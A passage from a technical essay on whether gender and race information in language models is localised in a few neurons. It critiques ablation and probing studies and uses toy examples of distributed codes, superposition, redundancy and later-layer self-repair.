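Here μ_g and σ_g² are the mean and variance of a hidden unit's activation on one category of sentence, such as feminine, and μ_¬g and σ_¬g² are the mean and variance on the other two categories combined. The threshold for d is 0.5. A unit must also be active often enough, and clearly more often for its own category than for the others.

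A strict cutoff is suitable for finding neurons that clearly prefer one category, but it leaves out neurons with small gaps, which a probe can combine. Suppose 1,000 of the 14,336 hidden units in one layer of Llama have a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between feminine and masculine sentences, with independent noise. None of them would be near the threshold. By the formula for the artificial layer in an earlier section, D² is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, so a linear probe that uses only these units would be right 94.3% of the time. Real units share some of their noise, which would probably lower the probe's accuracy, but the threshold does not limit it.

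The cutoff in *The Devil is in the Neurons* has a similar effect, because it depends on the highest score. If one neuron scores 1 and a hundred others score 0.19 each, only the first passes, although the others total 19. BERT averaged about one gender neuron because a single unit usually scored far above the rest, but the rest may still contribute.

### Keeping one gender's neurons

In their main experiment, You and colleagues asked a model to rewrite a sentence in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. While it did so, they masked the neurons for the other two categories and left those for the requested one active, so the experiment was not meant to remove gender altogether. If they had found the right neurons, words of the requested kind should have become more common, or at least no rarer, and words of the other two kinds should have become rarer.

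The effects on word counts were mostly small. On the larger of the two datasets, feminine words rose from 7.55% to 8.44% of all words in Llama's feminine rewrites, and from 7.98% to 8.15% in Qwen's. On the smaller dataset, the corresponding change in Qwen was 0.07 percentage points, and it disappeared when the threshold for d was raised from 0.5 to 0.7.

Human ratings show a clearer benefit. Two annotators judged that 99.0% and 94.4% of rewrites had the requested gender with masking, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without it. However, in one annotator's ratings, masking also reduced the share of rewrites that preserved the original meaning, from 93.4% to 85.9%.

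One reported success appears to be a sign error. According to the summary, feminine words fell by 0.65 percentage points in Llama's masculine rewrites on the larger dataset. In the full results, they rose by that amount, from 0.89% before masking to 1.54% after, so masking seems to have increased the use of words it was meant to suppress.

You et al. compare their neurons with those found by two other search methods, which usually disturbed the output more. They don't compare their neurons with random ones, and they never mask all three sets at once. Every condition leaves the neurons for one category active, and the search chose those neurons because their activations differ between categories. A refitted probe would probably succeed in each condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would remain if all the named neurons were removed.

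### Starting from a probe

Another way to find these neurons is to start with a probe and identify which neurons it relies on. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) applies this method to GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. The neurons in this study are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, 64 per head, not hidden units of MLP blocks.

The probe gets the activations for two versions of a StereoSet sentence in random order and has to identify which version is the stereotype. It doesn't predict gender or race. For example, one version describes a Hispanic person as dirty and the other as clean. The ethnic group is the same in both, so recognising it doesn't help. A probe could do well on this pair just by detecting which adjective is negative.

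D'Souza ranked the attention heads by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. It adds the heads to the probe's input one at a time, in random order, and averages how much each head improves the result when it arrives:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[v(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi(i))\big]$$

Here π is a random order of the heads, B_π(i) is the set of heads before head i in that order, and v is how well the probe does with a given set of heads. Because the number of possible orders is enormous, D'Souza used 200 random ones. D'Souza then repeated the calculation to rank individual neurons within the top 10% of heads, and zeroed the neurons with positive values.

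Shapley values divide credit among redundant copies of the same information. Suppose two heads each contain a complete copy of a label. Whichever is added first raises the probe's accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 25 points. With ten copies, each head gets 5 points. As the number of copies grows, each one's score falls, and some are more likely to fall outside the top 10%. Zeroing the selected neurons would then leave complete copies from which a new probe could recover the label.

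D'Souza reports that a small subset of neurons carries most of the stereotype signal, but that ablating high-impact neurons had minimal effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. By contrast, the start-token neurons strongly affected the output but held no information about gender. The weak effect of D'Souza's ablation does not necessarily mean that the signal survived elsewhere in the heads. The models may not have been using it, or they may have relied on MLP blocks, which this experiment did not alter.

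### Race

The evidence is weaker for race than for gender. Hu and colleagues also started from a probe, trained on the final layer to predict race, and used it to pick hidden units from the last four MLP layers. They tested these units by flipping the signs of their activations to push against the racial group, and concluded that the representation of race is distributed.

That conclusion rests on two observations: the interventions had a limited effect on the model's output, and the units identified were varied. Neither shows how much information about race the other neurons hold. A varied set of units could still include every race neuron, and some of its units could be proxies. For instance, a unit that promotes the names of languages and another that promotes the names of countries might both be mistaken for race neurons, because each would help a model predict someone's background.

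Flipping the sign of the named neurons' activations also leaves information in those neurons. If the intervention replaces an activation a with −5a, a refitted linear probe can recover the original contribution exactly by dividing that neuron's weight by −5. The probe's success would therefore not show that race was encoded elsewhere.

A model's answers are an unreliable guide to what it encodes about race. On the clinical notes in this study, Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. It may have been unable to distinguish the two groups, or it may have separated them well internally but put its threshold in the wrong place. If every Asian patient scored above 10 on some internal scale and every White patient scored between 5 and 8, a model with its threshold at 6 would label many White patients as Asian, while a new probe with its threshold at 9 would classify every patient correctly.

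*The Devil is in the Neurons* reported about 1 neuron for gender and 15 for ethnicity in BERT. This may not mean that gender is more localised than race, because a larger count can simply mean that the top neuron stood out less. The ethnic labels also mix race with nationality, with pairs such as Black and White, Hispanic and American, and Indian and British. Some of the neurons might therefore respond to nationality.

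Martra and colleagues more cautiously describe the hidden units they zeroed as regulating the model's response to demographic attributes, rather than storing the attributes themselves. This is a sensible reading of an experiment that measured the model's outputs. A probe refitted after the units are removed could test it, since the probe's accuracy should barely change if the units only regulate how the model uses demographic information.

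### What a refitted probe would probably find

Refitted linear probes would probably still find gender after most of these ablations. The largest fixed sets described here contain 50 neurons, or fewer than two hidden units per layer if spread evenly over Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. To meet the equal-means criterion, the other 14,334 units in each layer would need to have no gender gap. The small overlap between searches makes that even less likely, because it shows that many other units also affect gendered words. The same numerical argument applies to race, but no result for race is as direct as Llama's correct answers about sisters.

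Veloso and Schütze already have most of what such a test would need, including the neuron rankings and labelled prompts. A researcher could use the factual prompts to train a probe on the hidden units that remain in each affected layer. The stereotype prompts would be less suitable because their labels record what people associate with nurses or pilots, and a probe trained on them would learn to detect that association.

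The vocabulary would need to be larger, however, because GKnow contains only ten feminine and ten masculine names. With so few, a probe might learn to recognise individual names, and its score on names held out for testing would be very uncertain.

A new test should also match the random control units to the named neurons by layer and variance. Fifty random hidden units in Llama had almost no effect on the output, perhaps because many of them were barely active on these short prompts.

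## Distributed, redundant, in superposition or merely missed

A refitted probe could still detect gender without the named neurons for at least six reasons, only some of which involve a distributed code or superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a layer's activations in a form that helps to define them:

$$h=\sum_f x_f W_f$$

Here h is the list of activations, and a feature f is some property of the input, such as "mentions a dog" or "refers to a woman". The number x_f is the feature's strength in that input. W_f is the feature's direction, which gives the amount that it adds to each neuron. The six explanations are:

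1. A distributed code without superposition. Gender is a single feature whose direction runs across many neurons, and the layer has room for all its features, meaning that no feature's direction is a combination of the others'. Removing neurons should lower a refitted probe's accuracy gradually, because each holds a small part of the signal.
2. Redundant copies. Two or more separate groups of neurons each hold the whole signal, so a probe does as well with one group as with all of them. Accuracy should stay level until the last copy starts to go.
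3. Superposition. The layer holds more features than it has neurons, so their directions have to overlap. Accuracy should again fall gradually, but removing gender should also disturb features that have nothing to do with it.
4. An incomplete neuron set. A small group of neurons carries the whole signal, but the search missed some of them. A longer or better list should bring a refitted probe down to chance after a few more neurons.
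5. A proxy. The remaining neurons hold other content, such as a person's occupation, and nothing about gender beyond what that content implies. A probe should do no better than chance once the women and men in the data have the same occupations.
6. Recomputation or compensation. The ablated layer no longer reveals gender, but a later layer works it out again from the rest of the text or changes its output in response to the ablation. A probe should fail at the ablated layer and succeed further on.

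Several of these can be true of the same network.

### What people mean by "distributed"

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) shows how much the word "distributed" covers, using an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. A layer has to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, with one for each object, or eight, with one for each shape and one for each colour. It could also use four neurons and give each object its own pattern of on and off across them.

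People call both the eight-neuron code and the four-neuron code distributed. The eight-neuron code has a neuron for red, so a linear probe can read red from it. The four-neuron code takes superposition to its limit, and a linear probe generally can't pick out a colour from it. If a linear probe succeeds on a layer, the layer probably hasn't packed its features that tightly.

In the sixteen-neuron code, a linear probe can detect red by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although Olah would not say that this layer has a feature for red. A language model could likewise have separate neurons for "sister", "queen" and "actress" but no gender feature. A probe would read gender from these neurons, and after the "sister" neuron was deleted, it would still read gender for "queen" and "actress".

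Olah also mentions that a code can be distributed trivially, because its features don't line up with the neurons. Whether they should line up depends on the kind of neuron. The MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with single units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and end up with the same model. Similarly, if a face recognition system compares embeddings by the angle between them, rotating them all doesn't change the results.

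So there was little reason to expect gender to sit on a single coordinate of an embedding. Klein and colleagues removed dimension 211 from the final layer of a Dutch BERT and gender information remained, as this argument predicts whether or not the layer uses superposition.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features in superposition: the text mentions a date, refers to a woman or contains computer code. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Elhage and colleagues expect this arrangement to be best for three equally important and equally rare features.

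| Feature present | Both neurons | Second neuron deleted | "Woman" direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.866 |
| Woman | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, −0.866) | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

(The last column gives the position along the one direction that remains.)

After the second neuron is removed, texts about women still produce a value of −0.5, but so does computer code, so no probe can distinguish them. If the four kinds of text are equally common, a refitted probe can identify every text about a woman but will also misclassify every piece of code as one. Its balanced accuracy is 83%, which looks as if much of the gender signal has survived.

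Removing the "woman" direction works better. Texts about women move to 0 and the other texts also average 0, so by the equal-means theorem a linear probe does no better than chance. Dates and code remain easy to tell apart, although each signal is a little weaker. A nonlinear probe still gets 83%, because it can classify texts at both 0.866 and −0.866 as not about women.

Elhage and colleagues define superposition through the overlaps between directions. If W is the matrix with the three directions as its columns, the overlaps are:

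$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A layer exhibits superposition if this matrix has no inverse. Here it has none, because three directions in two dimensions can't be independent.

The overlaps are harmless when only one feature is present, because a later neuron that ignores negative inputs will filter out the −0.5s. But a text about a woman that also mentions a date is represented at (0.5, 0.866), where both features read at half strength. A text with all three features is represented at (0, 0), the same as a text with none, so the scheme only works if features rarely occur together.

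### Is gender rare enough?

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance with two neurons. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

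*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Gender is therefore a poor candidate in a face recognition network, because nearly every photograph shows a person whom an annotator would label as a woman or a man. The case is less clear in language models, since most tokens don't refer to anyone, but gender is still far more common than the minor public figures whom Elhage and colleagues give as examples of very rare features. This argument comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues are unsure how much of it carries over to real networks. The answer may also vary by layer. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated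 to a single high-level feature.

Whether gender is in superposition can also depend on how features are counted. The toy networks tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions. Suppose a network puts "refers to a woman" at +1 and "refers to a man" at −1 on the same axis. The same network fits the definition of superposition if these are counted as two features sharing one dimension, but not if gender is counted as one feature that can be positive or negative.

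A polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, is weak evidence of superposition, though researchers often treat it as a sign. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), both neurons respond to both features. This isn't superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the directions don't overlap. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that polysemantic neurons have other causes, and the 2024 survey cites an argument that they can arise by accident from regularisation and noise during training.

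### How accuracy falls as neurons go

Refitting the probe repeatedly while removing more and more neurons gives a curve instead of the single number from one refit. The researcher should draw one curve with the highest-ranked neurons removed first and another with neurons removed in random order.

The two curves show different things. The table compares three artificial layers of 1,000 neurons with the same starting accuracy. In the first, 60 neurons share the gender signal equally and the rest have none. The second is the layer described earlier, with 50 strong and 950 weak neurons. The third has 20 gender neurons and two exact duplicates of each, including the noise. The ranking happens to list one complete set of 20 after another. Apart from the duplicates, every neuron has independent noise.

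| Neurons removed | 60 gender neurons | Spread over all 1,000 | Three copies of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 40 highest-ranked | 86.0% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 60 highest-ranked | 50% | 93.7% | 50% |
| 500 at random | about 90.7% | about 90.7% | about 96.0% |

If a search had found only 40 neurons, all three layers would have passed the usual test for a surviving signal. Removing 20 more distinguishes the layer that spreads gender across all its neurons from the two that keep it in 60. Removing neurons in random order then distinguishes those two from each other, because a random deletion rarely hits all three copies of the same neuron. But random removal can't distinguish 60 gender neurons from 1,000, since removing half the layer removes half the signal in both cases.

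### Rankings that miss neurons

The curve for the ranked order depends on the ranking, and every practical ranking is an approximation. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that finding the best set of neurons of a given size is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can guarantee finding that set for a large layer in a reasonable time.

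"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" compares three ways of ranking neurons in multilingual BERT, treating each of the 768 coordinates of a word's activations as a neuron. The first ranks neurons by their weights in a linear probe. The second adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations. The third, the paper's own method, Probeless, ranks neurons by the difference between the groups' average activations. The experiments used each ranking in its original order and in reverse, along with a random order, and gave the selected neurons to two different classifiers. They covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

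In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. One probe did better with neurons taken in random or even reversed order than the other did with the top-ranked ones. Someone who used a different probe for each ranking could mistake a good probe for a good ranking. When the probe was held fixed, the rankings usually did put informative neurons first. The one-at-a-time method produced better small sets of neurons, and ranking by the probe's weights produced better large ones.

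Simpler rules of thumb can do badly. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review experiments on image networks in which a neuron's preference for one class said little about how much its ablation would reduce overall accuracy. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% that mattered most for accuracy. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, where unrelated lists would overlap by 10%. (By "neuron" they mean a single weight, so this is only an analogy for hidden units.)

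Antverg and Belinkov also changed the top-ranked neurons and observed the model's predictions. For grammatical gender in Spanish, when they set 50 neurons in layer 2 to zero, only 1% of the predicted words were wrong. When they moved the same 50 neurons towards the other gender's average, 49% were wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender or an equivalent.

An ordinary distributed code, without redundancy, could explain why pushing the 50 neurons changes the model's answer but zeroing them does not. The push was the stronger intervention, moving the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the gap between the genders. Suppose the 50 neurons supply a fifth of the score that separates masculine from feminine. Zeroing them leaves the other four fifths, so the answer stays the same. Pushing them by three times their gap moves the score by 60% of the distance between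 the genders, enough to cross the midpoint.

Redundancy can also distort a ranking. If two neurons are identical, a probe can put all its weight on one, and ranking by weight then places the other near the bottom. Refitting the probe and ranking the neurons again after each removal, the neuron version of Jiang's repeated deletions, fixes this because the copy moves to the top once the first is removed. If the refitted probe reaches chance after 60 neurons in a layer of 8,192, the original set was merely incomplete. No short list would have been enough if the search keeps finding useful neurons through most of the layer.

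### Rotating the layer

Even a long list of demographic neurons doesn't show that single neurons encode gender better than random mixtures of neurons would. A researcher can test this by multiplying every activation vector by the same random rotation matrix, so that each new coordinate mixes all the neurons, and then ranking and deleting those coordinates instead. The rotation doesn't change how well a refitted linear probe does on the full layer. But if gender was concentrated in a few neurons, the rotation spreads it over all the coordinates, and deleting the top few lowers the probe's accuracy much less than deleting the top few neurons did.

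The layer with 50 strong and 950 weak neurons does surprisingly badly on this test. Deleting its strong "gender neurons" lowers a probe's accuracy hardly more than deleting the best 50 of 1,000 arbitrary mixtures. A refitted probe still reaches 93.8% without the strong neurons. After a random rotation, deleting the 50 coordinates with the largest gaps leaves it at about 94.4%, because some coordinates get large gaps by luck. In a layer where one neuron holds the same total signal, deleting that neuron lowers accuracy to 50%, but deleting the best 50 coordinates after a rotation again leaves it at about 94.4%.

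Rotating the activations shows whether gender lines up with individual neurons. This test is most informative for hidden units, where there is a reason to expect that alignment. It can't detect superposition, because rotation preserves every angle between features. If the columns of W are the feature directions and R is the rotation, then (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW.

### Damage to other features

If a layer stores gender in superposition with other attributes, removing gender should also damage some of them. A researcher can test this by refitting probes for unrelated attributes, such as topic or verb tense, after the removal and comparing them with probes from the intact layer.

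Deleting neurons is a poor way to run this comparison, because a neuron can contribute to several features even without superposition. In the two-feature example with directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), deleting the second neuron reduces both features to 0.707 and makes them impossible to tell apart. Removing the first feature's direction is more informative, because it leaves the second feature at full strength, whereas removing one feature's direction in the triangle shrinks the other features from 1 to 0.866.

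A drop that small may not affect accuracy, so the researcher should also check the probe's log loss or description length. Even a measurable drop shows only that directions overlap. For example, features at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, and removing the first direction shortens the second feature from length 1 to 0.8, but these are only two features in two neurons. To establish superposition, someone would have to show that the layer has more features than neurons, and nobody has a complete list of a real network's features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues named a statistical test for superposition as an open question. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) still described the related interference between weights as a central issue for explaining a whole model.

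### Matching the texts

Changing the data can show whether a probe relies on a proxy for gender, such as occupation. If each occupation has equal numbers of women and men, a probe that detects only occupation will predict gender with 50% accuracy. Sentence pairs such as "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift" control for more than occupation, because they differ by only one word.

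The probe has to be both trained and tested on matched texts. If it is trained on the original mix, it may learn to rely on occupation and then fail the matched test, even when the layer also holds gender separately. For race, matching would have to cover languages and countries, because Hu and colleagues found units that promote their names.

This test removes only the proxies that someone thought to match. A score that remains may come from another proxy, such as topic or writing style.

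### Later layers that make up for the loss

If a probe finds gender in the remaining hidden units of the ablated layer, repair by later layers cannot explain the result. If the probe fails there but succeeds a few layers later, such repair is a serious possibility.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a language model with 7 billion parameters could compensate for a disrupted attention layer, although nobody had trained it to cope with missing parts. They gave the model prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt. In their example, when they ablated layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer than before. They couldn't tell whether layer 20 had replaced the lost features or had only made up for their effect on the answer. A probe for gender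 should find a difference only if the later layer had replaced the features.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that it adds to the score of the correct next word, without any help from later components. They define self-repair as:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

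If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the apparent compensation came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation makes the stream 10% shorter, normalisation divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains grows by about 11%. The model then looks as if it has compensated, even though no later component has computed a replacement for what was removed. This rescaling can't restore information about gender that the ablation removed.

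Neither experiment involved gender neurons, and replacing a whole attention layer disrupts a network far more than zeroing a few hidden units. But the method is easy to apply to gender neurons by comparing a later component's output with and without the ablation. That output will change if the component is compensating, and stay about the same if attention would have copied gender from "her" anyway.

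### Concepts that come back after retraining

Engineers often train a model briefly after deleting neurons, which can restore a removed concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They used Probeless to rank each model's neurons by their response to place names, then pruned the highest-ranked half. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of labels that were right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. Place names now activated neurons in earlier layers more strongly, including some that had previously responded to similar words.

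This recovery doesn't show that information about place names survived the pruning. The place names were still in the input, and retraining used the correct labels to adjust the network's weights. In a plain ablation test, only the probe learns, so the network can't form a new code.

As a control, Lo and colleagues also pruned a random half of DistilGPT2. This reduced its F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, which they report as a bigger drop than pruning the place-name neurons caused. They suggest that the random neurons captured no coherent concept. The result is still puzzling, because if the model relied mainly on the top-ranked neurons, removing those should have reduced F1 more.

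### A case where a few neurons do matter

Some attributes seem to depend on very few neurons. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia. They ablated each network's 1,300 units one at a time and checked whether the network still preferred the correct form of an adjective or participle. In French, an adjective must match the gender of its noun, as in "la robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue" ("the dress that I like a lot is blue").

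Each network had between one and five units whose removal seriously disrupted agreement, by more than 40% in some constructions. In the network described in most detail, one unit mattered for gender in general, another for the gender of plural nouns and a third for tracking sentence structure. Removing almost any other unit made little difference. This is much stronger localisation than any demographic neuron set has shown.

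An LSTM is also a better setting for a probe than a transformer. It has no attention, so it has to carry the gender of "robe" forward in its state until it reaches "bleue". Sukumaran and colleagues plotted the activity of the gender units over whole sentences and found that it clustered by gender, so those units hold gender information, but they didn't train a new probe on the remaining units. Probing the remaining units at "beaucoup", halfway through the sentence, would show whether they hold it too.

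The ablations mostly hurt performance on feminine nouns, and Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine gender may have a redundant or diffuse code. But a single unit could produce the same pattern. If it is at 1 after feminine nouns and 0 after masculine ones, setting it to zero makes every noun look masculine, so the network gets the feminine nouns wrong and the masculine ones right even though gender is encoded nowhere else.

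Grammatical gender is a property of words, not a demographic attribute. The French word "robe" (dress) is feminine whoever wears the dress, and a network trained on French needs that one fact in many sentences. Information about a person's gender or race reaches a network through names, pronouns, occupations and many other cues, so there is less reason to expect the network to represent it in one place.

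### Pairs that no probe can separate

Even with all these tests, a gender probe can't distinguish a distributed code from superposition, because it uses only the activations and the gender labels. Suppose one layer of 768 neurons represents gender and 700 other features, while another layer of the same size represents gender and 7,000 rarer ones. If the activations for women have the same distribution in both layers, and so do the activations for men, every gender probe will get the same score in both, before and after any deletion.

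Whether an attribute counts as distributed or redundant depends on how accurately a probe must read it. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time using any one of ten neurons with independent noise, and close to 100% of the time using all ten. The attribute is redundant if 95% is good enough, because any one neuron is sufficient, but distributed if the standard is 99%, because the probe then needs more than one.

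The same neurons can be both a redundant copy and a set that the search missed. If a search identifies 20 gender neurons and overlooks another 20 that hold the same signal, the code is redundant and the search was incomplete. A probe can find the second group, but its result is no reason to prefer one description over the other.

Finally, a probe can't separate an attribute from a proxy that always accompanies it. Matching Elazar and Goldberg's tweets for dialect, for example, would remove most of what their race label records. Similarly, annotators label faces as feminine or masculine by hair, clothing, make-up and face shape, so matching photographs on all of these would leave both the annotators and the probe with no basis for the label.

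## An attribute can be readable without being used

Finding gender in a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. A claim about "gender neurons" usually treats three questions as one: whether a probe can read gender from the layer, whether the network's output depends on gender, and whether the named neurons are responsible for that dependence.

A toy hiring model shows how the answers can come apart. It has three neurons, and an applicant's score is their weighted sum, with weights a_i. If neuron i's average activation differs by δ_i between women and men, the gap between the groups' average scores is:

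$$\text{output gap}=\sum_i a_i\,\delta_i$$

A linear probe can read gender if any δ_i is nonzero. The average score depends on gender if the whole sum is nonzero. A set of neurons accounts for that dependence if its terms add up to the whole sum.

Let the gaps be 1, 3 and 0 and the weights 2, 0 and 5. (The third neuron might hold years of experience, which average the same for women and men here.) With independent noise of variance 1 in each neuron, ablation gives:

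| Neuron ablated | Output gap | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 94.3% |
| First | 0 | 93.3% |
| Second | 2 | 69.1% |
| Third | 2 | 94.3% |
| First and second | 0 | 50% |

The first neuron produces the entire gap in scores between groups. The second holds most of the readable signal but has no effect on the score. Ablating the third changes nearly everyone's score but leaves the gap the same, so an experimenter has to measure the gap as well as whether the output changed. In a real network, the later layers are nonlinear and the weights a_i would vary with the input, but the three questions remain separate.

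### Four possible results

An experiment that ablates a neuron set, checks the output and refits a probe can end in four ways:

| Output | Refitted probe | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Succeeds | The neurons affect this behaviour, but the attribute is still in the layer |
| Changes | Fails | The network may have needed the attribute, provided that random ablations do much less damage |
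| Stays the same | Succeeds | This behaviour doesn't need these neurons, though it may still need the attribute |
| Stays the same | Fails | This behaviour doesn't need the attribute in any form that the probe could read |

The most important case for demographic neurons is when ablating them changes the output but leaves the attribute readable. If the ablation shrinks the gap between groups more than random ablations do, that supports the claim that gender influences the output through these neurons. But one successful probe on the remaining neurons is enough to refute the claim that gender is localised in them. So if someone refitted a probe after Martra and colleagues' ablation and it succeeded, the attribute could still influence the output through the ablated neurons.

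If removing the "demographic neurons" doesn't change a network's output but the attribute is still readable, later layers may be using another copy of it. The unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the attribute.

### Less stereotyping, similar recognition

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, by Shan and Mueller, reports that ablating learned features, rather than neurons, changed the output but left the attribute available, for both gender and race. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at once. Ideally, each number tracks one recognisable property of the text.

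The experiment gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight occupations and asked it to label each item with a gender or a race. Names test recognition. Occupations test stereotyping, because "janitor" has no race. The bias score for an occupation is the KL divergence between the model's labels and an even split:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

P(c) is the share of answers that give label c, and R(c) is the share c would get in an even split. The score is zero if the model uses every label equally often.

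Shan and Mueller ranked the features either by gradient attribution or by how strongly their activations correlated with a label. They zeroed the top 100 in each layer, and also tried removing only the features on both lists. Some of the results were:

| Features ablated | Correct on names | Occupation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, attribution on names | 88.0% | 0.644 |
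| Gender, attribution on occupations | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Race, none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race, attribution on names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, attribution on occupations | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race, correlation on occupations | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Race, both lists on names | 95.1% | 1.784 |

The best ablation for race reduced the bias score by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two percentage points. For gender, the best attribution-based ablation reduced the score by 6%, and most occupations hardly changed. Better evidence for gender comes from a separate test on 240 sentences in which a pronoun goes against the usual gender of an occupation. Ablating the attribution features raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%.

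The correct labels for names, like Llama's answers about sisters, show that information about gender and race still reaches the output, but they don't show what of it remains in each ablated layer.

The method also increased bias in several tests. Removing the race features on both lists nearly doubled the bias score. When the model assigned education levels to occupations, removing the attribution features raised bias by 75.5%, because the model started answering "Bachelor" for almost everything, while removing the correlation features lowered bias by 30.7%. When the prompt format put the label before the item instead of after it, every race ablation reduced accuracy on names and increased bias.

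Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. That seems too strong for race, where the result depends on the choice of features and even on the order of words in the answer. Many of the top features respond to dates, computer code or technical language. They may be proxies for stereotypes about competence, as Shan and Mueller suggest, or they may just help the model write a formatted list. The second explanation would fit with the different results when the label came first.

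### Gender inside debiased models

A model can also produce less biased output after training while gender becomes easier to read inside it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, trained new probes on BERT and RoBERTa after several debiasing methods. They used the biographies from Bias in Bios and measured description length at every layer. Their score, called compression, is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. A higher score means that gender is easier to read. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, but its scores of over 20 only make sense this way.)

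One method continued BERT-base's training with more dropout, which switches off activations at random. The model then did better on all three bias benchmarks in the study, though the gains were small. On CrowS-Pairs, for instance, where 50 is unbiased, its score moved from 58.0 to 57.3. But compression in the final layer rose slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63, which means the attribute became easier to read from that layer.

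Counterfactual data augmentation, which rewrites gendered words in the training text, produced the largest reduction. When BERT-large was trained on this text from the start, its final-layer compression was 11.98, compared with 23.08 for the ordinary model. Applying the method to the finished model lowered compression only to 20.34.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar recommend debiasing during training for this reason, but gender is still easy to read from even their best model. Sending a binary gender label takes 1 bit without a probe. With a probe, it takes about 0.04 bits before debiasing (a compression of 23.08) and about 0.08 bits in their best model (a compression of 11.98).

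### When the model hardly uses what it encodes

Mistral-7B encodes detailed information about demographic groups but hardly uses it when answering survey questions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) described people to the model by two attributes at a time, such as race and religion ("Asian" and "Hindu") or age group and political party. The 169 combinations fall into six types, three of which include race and none of which include gender.

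The first test compared how differently the groups had answered real Pew Research Center surveys with how far apart the model's activations for those groups were. A high correlation between these distances means that the groups are arranged inside the model much as they are in public opinion, which Robbani calls fidelity. The test covered 1,089 places: the residual stream at 33 points, all 1,024 attention heads and the output of each of the 32 MLP blocks. With corrections for picking the best of so many places, the best heads reached correlations of about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race with religion. One head, number 16 in layer 11, had a significant correlation for all six types.

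The second test measured whether the model's answers depend on identity. It used the Wasserstein distance W, which counts how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into another:

$$\text{shift}=W(\hat p_A,p_B)-W(\hat p_{\text{new}},p_B)$$

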